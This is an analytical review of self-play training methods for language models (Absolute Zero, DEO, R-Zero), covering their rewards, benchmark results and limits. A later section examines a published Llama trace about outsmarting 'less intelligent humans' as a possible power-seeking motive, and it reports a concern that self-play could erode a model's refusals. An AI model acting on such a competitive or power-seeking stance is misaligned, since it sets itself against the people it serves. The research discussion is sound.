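|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rewarded solve rate | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Expected reward there | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

With two attempts, the expected reward is exactly p(1 − p). With more attempts, the peak moves towards p = 0, because the solver is more likely to solve a very hard puzzle at least once. In the limit, the best puzzle for the proposer is one that the solver almost never gets right. The number of attempts therefore affects both the precision of the estimate and the puzzle difficulty that maximizes the proposer's expected reward. Someone who ran AZR with 64 attempts to reduce the noise would also train the proposer to write much harder puzzles.

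This preference for hard puzzles did not obviously hurt the solver. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced the reward with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solve rate s is one half. Final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward. That difference could be noise, but there was no sign that favoring puzzles solved about half the time helps.

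### Benchmark results

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to several models from the Qwen2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers in the names give the size in billions of weights, and the "Coder" versions had extra pretraining on code. The tests comprised three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems, and the overall score is the average of the two subject averages. The absolute scores are now only of historical interest, since much stronger models have appeared since 2025. The changes from the base models are more informative:

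| Base model | Code | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

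The 7B Coder version scored 50.4, beating the best comparable model by 1.8 points, even though that model had trained on 57,000 problems from curated collections. Larger Coder models gained more. Most surprisingly, the Qwen models improved more in mathematics than in programming, although all the training puzzles were about Python.

Zhao and colleagues contrast this with models trained on curated programming problems, which gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. But most of those models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. It scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. Only two started from the same Coder model as AZR, which makes them a fairer comparison. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than AZR's 15.2.

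The starting score of 23.9 may also understate what the Coder model could do. The general 7B model scored 27.5 before Alibaba's instruction training and 37.0 after it, while AZR raised the Coder model's score to 39.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work through a problem and present the answer properly, using abilities the model already had.

Some of the tests are small. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, and each model gave one answer to each. The 7B Coder model went from two correct answers to six on the 2024 problems and from one to three on the 2025 problems. One more correct AIME answer raises the overall score by about 0.28 points, so a narrow lead over another model is weak evidence of a real difference. But a gain of 15 points across six mathematics tests is much too large to dismiss for this reason.

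It is less clear how much of the gain came from the model's own problem-setting. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver of the general 7B model, the overall score was just 1.4 points lower. A small reproduction also leaves the question open. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Lucy Wingard describes how she and two teammates spent about five days on it during a training course. They used a 3B Qwen model and limited the puzzles to finding inverses in arithmetic modulo a prime number. (For example, 5 is the inverse of 3 modulo 7, because 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.) Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds of training.

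However, the proposer did not learn to format its problems correctly until around step 180, and the solver trained on a ready-made problem whenever a proposal was malformed. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something close to ordinary RLVR. Accuracy fell when the proposer learned the format, though Wingard thinks the dip may have been temporary.

Wingard also points to a finding from around the same time that Qwen models can improve even with spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether the answers are right. Training AZR with random rewards would show how much of the gain on Qwen models required correct feedback on the puzzles. The Llama result is a partial check. AZR raised that model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a method that used 8,500 curated mathematics problems.

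### What "zero data" means

The paper's title describes reasoning "with zero data". In the NeurIPS version, Zhao and colleagues specify that the method uses no "external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on the output of another model, usually a stronger one. This describes the self-play stage, in which AZR trains without a supplied collection of problems and answers. The base model had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, most of it written by people. Minimo, which started with random weights and a few axioms, comes much closer to learning without data. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three types of puzzle and wrote the checks and the prompts.

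Its results depend heavily on what the base model already knows. The Coder version of the 7B model started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that programming skill helps a model gain more from the training. They also tried filling the initial buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower than with the model's own puzzles. The base model has apparently been trained on enough code to write its own starter exercises.

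Chae and colleagues tested whether self-play lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave AZR models and their base models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The tests used the 3B and 7B Coder models on two sets of programming problems and on AIME. The AZR models did better when given few attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though the final difference was not statistically significant. Training had mainly made correct answers more frequent on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

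Chae and colleagues also argue that this limit follows from the training method. An update changes the probabilities of answers that the model has sampled, so it cannot teach the model an answer whose probability is exactly zero. This rules out very little, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability. They therefore add a bound for very unlikely answers, under which one update can multiply their total probability by at most a constant. But this growth can compound over many updates. If the constant were 1.05, the total could grow by a factor of about 40 billion over 500 updates, the number in AZR's published settings. The bound therefore allows a long run to make a practically unreachable answer common, though the experiments on these small models found little sign of it.

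## What the Absolute Zero proposer learns

AZR's puzzles become harder as it trains. The proposer's reward could explain this, but so could the solver's updates, which change the same weights that write the puzzles, and the instructions, which ask for difficult puzzles from the start.

### Harder and more varied puzzles

Zhao and colleagues tracked the complexity and variety of the proposed programs during training. They measured complexity by how intricate a program's branches and loops were and by how many operations and variables it contained. They measured variety by how much a program's structure differed from the examples in the prompt and by how rare its output was among all earlier outputs. All four measures rose, although none was part of the reward.

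The measures of variety can rise for trivial reasons. A long program differs from short examples simply because it has more parts. The rarity score is 1 − p, where p is the share of recorded outputs equal to the new one. An output that has never occurred before scores 0.9 if it is the tenth in the record and 0.999 if it is the thousandth, so the score can rise as the record grows, even if the proposer doesn't change.

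The solver improves during training, so its solve rate in the training logs alone cannot show whether the puzzles are getting harder. Chae and colleagues therefore collected 800 deduction puzzles from successive stages of training and gave them all to the same two models, the trained AZR version of the 7B Coder model and its base model, with eight attempts per puzzle. Later puzzles had lower solve rates, and the models' answers to them were longer. The trained model also adjusted its answer length to puzzle difficulty more than the base model did.

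Some of the added difficulty may be clutter, as with the padded theorems. Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's programs with the solver's programs for the same job in induction tasks. The proposer's were slightly more complex on average, which the researchers interpret as an effort to make the code look convoluted. In one published abduction puzzle, the comments describe a zigzag pattern, a "hill-climbing" pattern and a further transformation of a scrambled list. But the transformation leaves every number unchanged, and the program reads only the list's length, not its values, so any list of 20 items, such as 20 zeros, is a correct answer.

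### Instructions that ask for difficulty

The reasoning trace for that puzzle begins by calling for a problem that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning", a phrase taken from the prompt. The prompt also describes the puzzle as an I.Q. test and lists difficulty and creativity among the criteria for judging it. For induction tasks, the prompt specifies something challenging but not impossible. A model that simply followed these prompts would write hard puzzles whether or not it preferred them.

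The instructions stay the same throughout training, so they cannot explain on their own why later puzzles are harder. The proposer's reward may be the cause. The solver's updates may also contribute, since a model that gets better at tracing programs may be able to write more intricate ones. The prompt's examples also change, because they come from a growing buffer of past puzzles. The model has to write something different from these examples, so harder ones could lead to still harder puzzles without any reward for difficulty. Measuring difficulty over a run that never rewards the proposer would help separate these causes.

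A failed experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a small hint about the proposer's motive. They sometimes required it to build a new program out of earlier ones, expecting the programs to grow more complex. Often the new program returned an earlier program's result unchanged, which satisfied the requirement but added no difficulty. This shortcut would be surprising in a model with a strong general drive towards harder problems, but less so in one that had learned only to write puzzles that earn a reward, since an old program can still be hard enough to earn one.

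### Training only the solver

A more direct test is to stop rewarding the proposer and see what is lost. Zhao and colleagues did this with the general 7B model. *CompassPlay* (2026), which introduces a different reward for the proposer, reports a similar comparison with the 7B Coder model. The two used different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Experiment and tests | Before training | Solver only | Both roles |
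|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, programming | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics | 27.5 | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, overall | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| *CompassPlay*, programming | 46.63 | 55.01 | 56.91 |
| *CompassPlay*, mathematics | 40.54 | 48.03 | 47.72 |

In the original experiment, training only the solver gave 80% of the overall gain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the proposer and solver may interfere when they share weights. Removing the past examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the overall score to 43.8, a larger drop than removing the proposer's reward caused.

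In the later comparison, solver-only training produced about 82% of AZR's gain in programming and slightly more than its full gain in mathematics. The AZR figures are averages over three runs, but there was only one solver-only run. In programming, the AZR runs had a standard deviation of 0.72 points. If solver-only runs vary as much, a gap at least as large as the observed 1.9 points would occur by chance about 15% of the time. In mathematics, the overall results were close, but scores on some individual tests differed widely in opposite directions. The solver-only run scored 66.1 against AZR's 60.7 on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. On the much smaller AMC23, it scored 37.7 against AZR's 43.9, which was lower than the model's score before training.

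In AZR's "solver only" runs, the proposer still changes because it shares weights with the solver. Training the proposer tends to matter more in systems where it would otherwise stay fixed. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports a consistent drop in performance across models and tests when the proposer is frozen, and attributes it to questions that stop becoming harder or more varied. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a solver facing a fixed proposer soon earned close to 0.9 of the maximum reward, which left it little to learn. AZR's solver-only runs may avoid this problem because their proposer keeps changing.

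A small effect on test scores doesn't rule out a larger effect on behaviour. Half of AZR's training examples reward the model for posing problems, and those updates could change its tendencies without making it better at mathematics. The solver-only model would be a good comparison, because it writes puzzles from the same prompts and learns to solve them but never receives a reward for their difficulty. If only the fully trained model chose harder tasks in unrelated settings, the proposer's reward would be the likely cause.

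### Harder problems from a frozen proposer

A system can also adapt its problems to the solver without changing the proposer at all. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, start from a calculation of what an ideally trained proposer would write. Let π₀(x) be the probability that a frozen language model writes problem x, and let r(x) be the problem's score. Suppose training maximised the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposer has moved from π₀. The best distribution would then be

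q(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This proposer can write the same problems as the frozen model, but it writes high-scoring ones more often. With β = 0.1, if one problem scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is about seven times what it is under π₀. The formula only reweights problems the frozen model can already write, so selecting high-scoring problems from that model's output can replace training.

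Their method, DEO, begins each round with 2,000 mathematics problems from the frozen model. The same model then rewrites each problem up to five times, for instance by adding a condition or asking for a different quantity. The solver attempts every new version nine times. Because there is no verifier, DEO scores each version by how much the attempts agree: r = 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A version with a higher score always replaces the old one. A version with a lower score replaces it with probability exp((r_new − r_old)/β), which is about 11% for a fall from 0.44 to 0.22. A penalty for repetitive problems also enters the comparison. The solver then trains on problems with moderate agreement, using its own most common answer as the correct one (a *pseudo-label*).

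Deng and colleagues compared DEO with R-Zero, a system that also uses pseudo-labels but trains a separate proposer. They also tested a control in which the frozen model's problems went to the solver without rewriting. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems after three rounds:

| Starting model | Before training | Frozen proposer, no rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
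| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO had the best average for all three models and took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero. But its lead in scores was small and uneven. R-Zero was ahead on the 4B model after the first and second rounds, and did better on general-knowledge and reasoning tests with two of the three models. The methods scored nearly the same on another 2,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the control, which used unedited problems, training a proposer gained 0.2 points with the 4B model and 1.1 with the 8B model, but lost 1.6 with the 3B model. R-Zero also had larger pools of problems in its runs with the two Qwen models.

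The rewriting moved the problems towards the desired difficulty. For the 4B model, the share in the target range of agreement rose from 51% to 69%. However, Deng and colleagues used the same responses to select the problems and to calculate these shares, so lucky samples may inflate the improvement. Low agreement can also mean that a problem is ambiguous.

This experiment shows that problems can become harder while the proposer's weights stay fixed. DEO's proposer was frozen, so it cannot have acquired a preference for difficulty. The experiment did not involve AZR, whose verifier supplies correct answers and whose training has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

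### Less randomness in the model's output

Chae and colleagues also measured *entropy*, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of each token. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95% and the other 5%. It fell during self-play, as it usually does in RLVR. It fell less when the 3B model received no updates for proposing, possibly because the model then trains on fewer examples per step. The proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's throughout.

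The puzzles grow more varied even as entropy falls. This is possible because a model can respond very predictably to a given prompt while reliably producing programs unlike the examples in that prompt. Low entropy is still a practical concern, because a model that rarely tries anything unusual has fewer unusual successes to learn from.

Self-play changed about 54% of the 7B Coder model's weights. This was more than in published models trained from the same base with ordinary RLVR, and less than in those trained to imitate written solutions. Training the proposer might explain the extra changes compared with the RLVR models, but those models also differ from the self-play model in other ways.

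Rewarding a 50% solve rate had slightly lowered accuracy, and it hardly changed the entropy curves. R-Zero uses nearly the same reward, and Chae and colleagues suggest that R-Zero's success comes mainly from other parts of the system.

### Can self-play go beyond the base model?

Chae and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what AZR can learn to solve. Their evidence uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, then

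pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise this figure for one attempt and lower it for many. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The trained model is ten times better with a single attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B. The AZR results showed a similar trend, but the base models' final lead was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues therefore suggest that self-play preserves the base model's range better than ordinary RLVR does. They may be right, but one of their tests, AIME, is so small that it could easily miss a real loss.

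Their theoretical argument adapts one that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made about RLVR. It treats each update as a reweighting of the answers to a prompt:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, w is larger for answers with higher rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, but language models almost never assign exactly zero, as Wu and colleagues point out in a later version of their paper.

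The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas real updates change weights that the model uses for all prompts. Practice on one puzzle can therefore affect answers to another, including answers that the model has never sampled. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten. The whole solution then appears about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter puzzles raises the success rate at each step to 80%, the solution appears in about 11% of attempts. A proposer that supplied those shorter puzzles could help the solver find solutions that no one could realistically have sampled from the base model.

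The theorem therefore does not rule out large gains in ability. Most of the evidence on whether they happen comes from ordinary RLVR. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after training, usually with at least 1,024 attempts per question. Of about 2,600 questions that one 1.5B model could solve either before or after training, it solved 48 only after and 175 only before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a model, when it always chose the most likely token, solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

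*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined 20 released models of up to 32B parameters, all trained from models that already wrote long reasoning traces. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or from answering correctly more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting problems lost in the same way.

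Gains beyond the base model seem more common in some other settings. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the base model could not solve a problem, since a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all sixteen 72% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that giving a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems it always failed improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR did. Chae and colleagues likewise list outside data as a way past the limit, along with deliberate exploration and a more capable base model.

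Chae and colleagues apply their theorem to the proposer as well as the solver. If self-play mainly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, a drive towards difficulty would probably have to grow from tendencies in the base model, though these could be very rare at first. If a tendency appears in one proposal in a thousand and its odds rise by 2% with each update, it will appear in half of all proposals after about 350 of AZR's 500 updates.

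## The Llama reasoning trace about outsmarting humans

If AZR's training strengthened a rare tendency in the base model, an early sign might appear in the reasoning traces. Zhao and colleagues published one trace that alarmed some readers. At step 132 of training, the Llama-3.1-8B version of AZR wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

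That line is the second of three sentences. In the first, the model calls for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output is very hard to work out, meant to keep "machine learning models such as Snippi guessing and your peers puzzling". The trace ends with "This is for the brains behind the future."

Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They quote only the last two sentences in their main text, and the plan for a Python function appears only in a figure near the end of the paper. Someone who read just the main text could easily think "the aim" was something larger than writing a puzzle.

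The Absolute Zero paper doesn't try to explain the trace. It says the Llama version "occasionally" produced worrying reasoning and reports "several instances", but prints only this one. It lists as a limitation that it did not address how to manage a system of self-improving components safely. It concludes that Absolute Zero reduces the need for people to supply tasks but still requires human oversight, and it calls for research on training methods that take safety into account.

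### The prompt behind the trace

The figure does not include the prompt, but the trace suggests that the model was acting as the proposer. A solver also writes a program in induction tasks, but that program has to match given examples, so there would be no reason to make it ludicrous or convoluted.

The wording also suggests that the model was responding to the proposer's prompt for deduction tasks. In that prompt, Zhao and colleagues ask for a program that requires deep reasoning "to deduce the output from the input". The same seven words appear ungrammatically in the trace, where the model describes a function that "is extremely difficult to deduce the output from the input". Copying a phrase from the prompt could easily produce this mistake. The abduction prompt words the phrase differently, since the task there is to deduce an input from an output.

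Other parts of the trace also have counterparts in the deduction prompt:

| Deduction prompt | Trace |
|---|---|
| A "new and unique" program that demands deep reasoning | A "ludicrous and convoluted" function |
| A "test subject" who will attempt the puzzle | Machine learning models, "your peers" and "less intelligent humans" |
| An "I.Q. test" | A contest between more and less intelligent groups |
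| An instruction to plan how the program will be challenging and creative | A short description of a very difficult program |

The trace also reads more like an assignment than a statement of the model's own wishes. It begins with a command, "Design", and never uses "I". The model can write in the first person, since a published trace of the same Llama version solving a puzzle begins "I know that".

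"Your peers" is also odd. If "all these groups" refers to the machine learning models and the peers, then the peers are the "less intelligent humans", and the "you" in the trace is presumably human too. On this reading, the model was imitating someone who sets a challenge for fellow programmers. But this reading depends heavily on a pronoun in a badly written text.

### Possible explanations

The most alarming interpretation is that the model had acquired a competitive motive. *「Reasoning, RLVR」论文*, a Chinese-language blog post, treats the trace as a sign of power-seeking. According to the post, calling humans "less intelligent" gives their welfare less weight, and without human feedback such tendencies would grow as the model became more capable. The post also points out that using human feedback would conflict with the premise of Absolute Zero, which is supposed to do without human data.

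The proposer's reward offers some support for a competitive motive, because it rises as the solver fails more often, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. Zhao and colleagues call the relationship between the two roles "mildly adversarial", meaning that when one earns more, the other often earns less. Treating the task as a contest would therefore be fairly accurate.

However, the only opponent in training is the same model in the solver role, so the reward does not explain why the model mentioned humans or ranked them below machines. Outsmarting them also seems to mean only giving them a puzzle they cannot solve. The model did not write about gaining influence, resources or new abilities, and its stated aim was to outsmart machines as well as people.

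The other AZR models are also evidence against this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained five Qwen models with the same rewards but report worrying traces only from Llama. If the reward commonly produced a competitive motive, some of the Qwen models should have shown it too, especially since they improved more than Llama did. This evidence is limited because the paper doesn't describe a systematic search through all the models' traces.

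In a May 2025 Hacker News discussion titled *Absolute Zero Reasoner*, a user called CGamesPlay argued that the competitive language must have come from information in the prompt. The prompt explains why the model planned a difficult puzzle and why it was thinking about intelligence. But the published instructions do not mention rival models, peers or the future, and they do not specify whether the test subject is human, so the model must have added those details.

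Some of the trace's wording could have come from the example puzzles in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the programs that filled the buffers before training, but not from those the model added later. By step 132, the proposer could have been reading comments it had written itself. It could have copied a boast or a made-up name from one of these comments into the trace, and from there into the comments of the next program. Only the full prompt would show whether this happened.

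Another Hacker News user, eru, suggested that the model was repeating talk from its pretraining data, since many people write online about deliberately unreadable code. Pretraining could also explain the slogan at the end and the comparison of machines with humans, a familiar theme in fiction and journalism. Even if such talk came from pretraining, AZR's training could have made it more common by rewarding responses that contained it.

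Finally, the trace may be partly nonsense from a weak model. After training, the Llama version solved 13.2% of MATH500 problems, compared with 78.6% for the AZR version of the 14B Coder model. On one of the three sets of programming problems, the Llama version's score fell from 53.7% to 50.8%.

The published solving trace shows how confused this model could be. The program in that puzzle compares the first four letters of "cookie" with "code" and returns False because they differ. The model wrote that one variable contained "codecandide", a string that appears nowhere in the program. It then concluded that the comparison succeeded, which would make the output True, but answered False anyway. Zhao and colleagues present this as an example of the model keeping track of variables. CGamesPlay objected that the reasoning is wrong from the second sentence on. The program can return only True or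 False, so a random guess would be right half the time.

"Snippi" may be a similar invention, perhaps a distortion of "snippet", which appears repeatedly in the prompt. A model that makes up strings while tracing a simple program could also write about outsmarting humans without aiming to outsmart them. The prompt and the pretraining data could explain why this subject appeared, which confusion alone does not.

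AZR scores the format of a response and the puzzle or answer in it, but does not score the wording of the trace. One of the solving traces from Zhao and colleagues switches from English to Chinese mid-sentence. Training can still change the wording, because each update also affects the reasoning that came before the puzzle. If boastful plans tended to produce puzzles that the solver found hard but solvable, training would make boasting more common, even though nobody had chosen to reward it. If boasting made no difference to the puzzles, the updates would strengthen it about as much as they weakened it, apart from random drift. Zhao and colleagues do not print the program that followed the trace or the reward it earned, so it is unclear whether this update made boasting more or less likely.

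It seems most likely that the prompt supplied the task and the idea of a test, the pretraining data supplied the language of a contest between humans and machines, and a weak model combined them clumsily. A competitive motive is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain the trace.

Even a real wish to outsmart the solver would not amount to a general drive. The model was almost certainly responding to a request for a difficult puzzle, and a skill, a role-bound habit or a general drive would each lead it to plan one. A wish to defeat others is also different from a wish to become more capable. A proposer can make a puzzle harder by adding pointless complications, as "ludicrous and convoluted" more or less suggests.

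### How surprising is one such trace?

At AZR's published batch size, the Llama version would have written about 25,000 proposals by step 132. If the untrained model wrote something like this once in 10,000 proposals, and training did not change that rate, there was a 92% chance that it would appear at least once by then. The paper does not report how many traces the researchers read or how they found this one.

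The paper also doesn't compare the trace with the untrained model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had that model's responses to the same proposer prompts, generated to fill the buffers, but they do not discuss the reasoning in them. Those responses might be too few to show whether the untrained model also writes such traces. If it wrote one in every 1,000 proposals, a sample of 256 would contain none about 77% of the time.

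It would be easy to sample many thousands of proposals from the untrained Llama model instead. For a fair comparison, both versions would need the same example puzzles. By step 132 the model had generated many of the examples during training, so a difference in the traces could otherwise come from the examples rather than the weights.

Zhao and colleagues said they were releasing their code, models and logs. If the logs include the full responses from the Llama run, researchers could count how often such traces occur at each stage of training. They could also check whether puzzles that follow boastful plans get higher rewards than other puzzles from the same training step.

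A rising count would still have more than one possible cause. New experiments could help to tell these apart:

| Experiment | Prompt and pretraining only | Random drift in wording | Motive strengthened by the proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the untrained model the same prompts | Such traces are about as common as after training | They are rarer than after training | They are rarer than after training |
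| Repeat the Llama run several times | They are about equally common in every run | Different runs develop different oddities | They become more common in most runs |
| Train only the solver | They remain about as common | Oddities still develop | They increase much less, if at all |
| Give the trained model tasks unrelated to puzzles | Its behaviour does not change | Its behaviour does not change consistently | It behaves more competitively, if the motive is general |

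The last experiment matters most for the question of a general drive, and it does not require reading the traces. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether the Llama version became more competitive, more hostile to people or more inclined to choose difficult tasks.

### Public response

People reacted to the trace with alarm, scepticism and jokes. On Hacker News, the user skerit asked who could blame the models "when we keep making them solve obnoxious little gotcha-puzzles".

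A user called alapmi quoted the trace on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, and asked how the field should think about a model that expands its own set of tasks. The user also posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew no comments. Alapmi argued that training on human feedback usually assumes a fixed environment, whereas here the model being trained also generates the tasks. Proposed safety methods such as debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge, might not work here.

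The replies in the LessWrong thread *Absolute Zero Alpha Zero for LLM* discussed the training method and did not analyse the trace. Much of the discussion was about whether RLVR can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. One person thought it very problematic to give an AI so much control over its own training. Another attributed the danger instead to learning from a reward signal rather than human data, no matter who sets the tasks. The same person expected little effect on supervision methods that already treat the model as a black box.

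One reply described a more specific way self-play could go wrong. The proposer might discover problems that are hard for the solver only because it finds them ethically distasteful, such as problems that involve hacking. The solver would then learn to overcome its reluctance. The writer feared this could lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

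AZR's reward would permit this, because a refusal counts the same as any other failed attempt. But the solver would already need some reluctance, and AZR starts from base models, which have had little training to refuse requests. The danger would be greater if someone applied the method to a finished chatbot. In the published trace, the model was planning a convoluted program rather than a distasteful one, so the trace is not an example of this problem.

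Matrice Jacobine posted a link to the paper by Zhao and colleagues on LessWrong on 12 May 2025. In the four comments, Vladimir Nesov pointed out alapmi's earlier post, and Marius Adrian Nicoară and Jacobine discussed whether to combine the two posts. None of the comments mentioned the trace.

Later work with AZR has mostly used Qwen models. Chae and colleagues trained only Qwen models because they had limited computing power, and Wingard left testing another model family to future work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports safety tests of AZR models, which were also Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. We therefore cannot tell from these studies whether the Llama result would recur in a second run.

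## R-Zero: posing problems without a way to check the answers

Absolute Zero gets its correct answers by running code, but a mathematics problem in ordinary language usually comes without a verifier. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains models on such problems anyway, using pseudo-labels in place of correct answers.

### Two copies and a vote

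R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, a proposer and a solver. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps with the solver's weights fixed, and then the solver trains for fifteen steps with the proposer's weights fixed.

The prompt asks the proposer for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times. If *p* is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns the score that DEO later also used:

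R = 1 − 2|p − ½|

| Rollouts that agree, out of 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Chae and colleagues tried the same formula in Absolute Zero, using the share of answers that were correct. R-Zero instead uses the share that agree with each other, so the reward would be the same even if all ten answers were wrong.

A repetition penalty discourages the proposer from writing one question over and over. The training program groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 look alike, each loses 0.25. The reward cannot fall below 0.

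After its five steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions for the solver to train on. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the program keeps only questions on which three to seven answers agree. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. During training, the solver receives a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise.

The prompt also tells the proposer to write down its own answer, but R-Zero does not use it. This gives up a possible advantage, since some problems are much easier to pose than to solve. Someone who multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors of the result already knows the answer. R-Zero would still use the solver's vote, even if most of the solver's answers were bad guesses. But a language model's answer to its own problem can also be wrong.

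### Full reward for an ambiguous question

Suppose the proposer generates the question "A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones. Ana draws a ball twice. What is the probability that both are red?" The answer is 9/25 if Ana puts the first ball back and 3/10 if she keeps it. If five rollouts give 3/10, four give 9/25 and one contains an error, then *p* is 0.5, so the proposer receives the full reward of 1 (before any repetition penalty) and the question passes the filter. The solver is then trained to answer 3/10, which assumes that Ana keeps the first ball, although the question does not state this.

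A clear but difficult problem that draws five correct answers and five different mistakes earns the same reward as an ambiguous one that splits the solver's answers evenly between two readings. Leaving out a condition is easier than inventing a good problem. An ambiguous problem stops earning reward once the solver settles on one reading, because its answers agree. The proposer then needs a new ambiguity or a harder problem, and the reward does not favour one over the other.

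Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a theorem about how much the solver still has to learn. It measures the distance between the current solver S and the best possible solver S* by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(S‖S*) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the solver near its starting point, and *p* is the solver's chance of earning its reward. The bound is highest at *p* = ½. But R-Zero rewards the solver for agreeing with the vote, so the theorem concerns how much the solver can still learn to agree with its earlier answers. This is the same as learning mathematics only to the extent that the vote is right.

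### The gains, and how much the proposer adds

Huang and colleagues report that three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven sets of mathematics problems by 6.49 points. Their detailed results also show substantial gains, but the sizes differ from the headline figures. In the main comparison, the mathematics average rises by 7.36 points, from 42.57 to 49.93. For general reasoning, the headline gain is 7.54 points, but the listed averages rise by only 4.81, from 26.34 to 31.15.

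Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from a proposer that had received no training:

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

Training the proposer added 4.9 points with the 4B model and 1.5 to 1.8 points with the others. Deng and colleagues found much less benefit in a similar comparison, so the value of training R-Zero's proposer is uncertain. Still, training on self-made questions helped in both studies.

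The finished product is the solver, which never trains on the proposer's reward. If rewarding a model for hard questions gave it a drive towards difficulty, that drive would be in the proposer's weights, much as Alice's habits stayed separate from Bob's. Huang and colleagues did try using a single model for both roles, which would let the proposer's reward affect the solver. It did worse in every round:

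| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct pseudo-labels | One model: score | One model: correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
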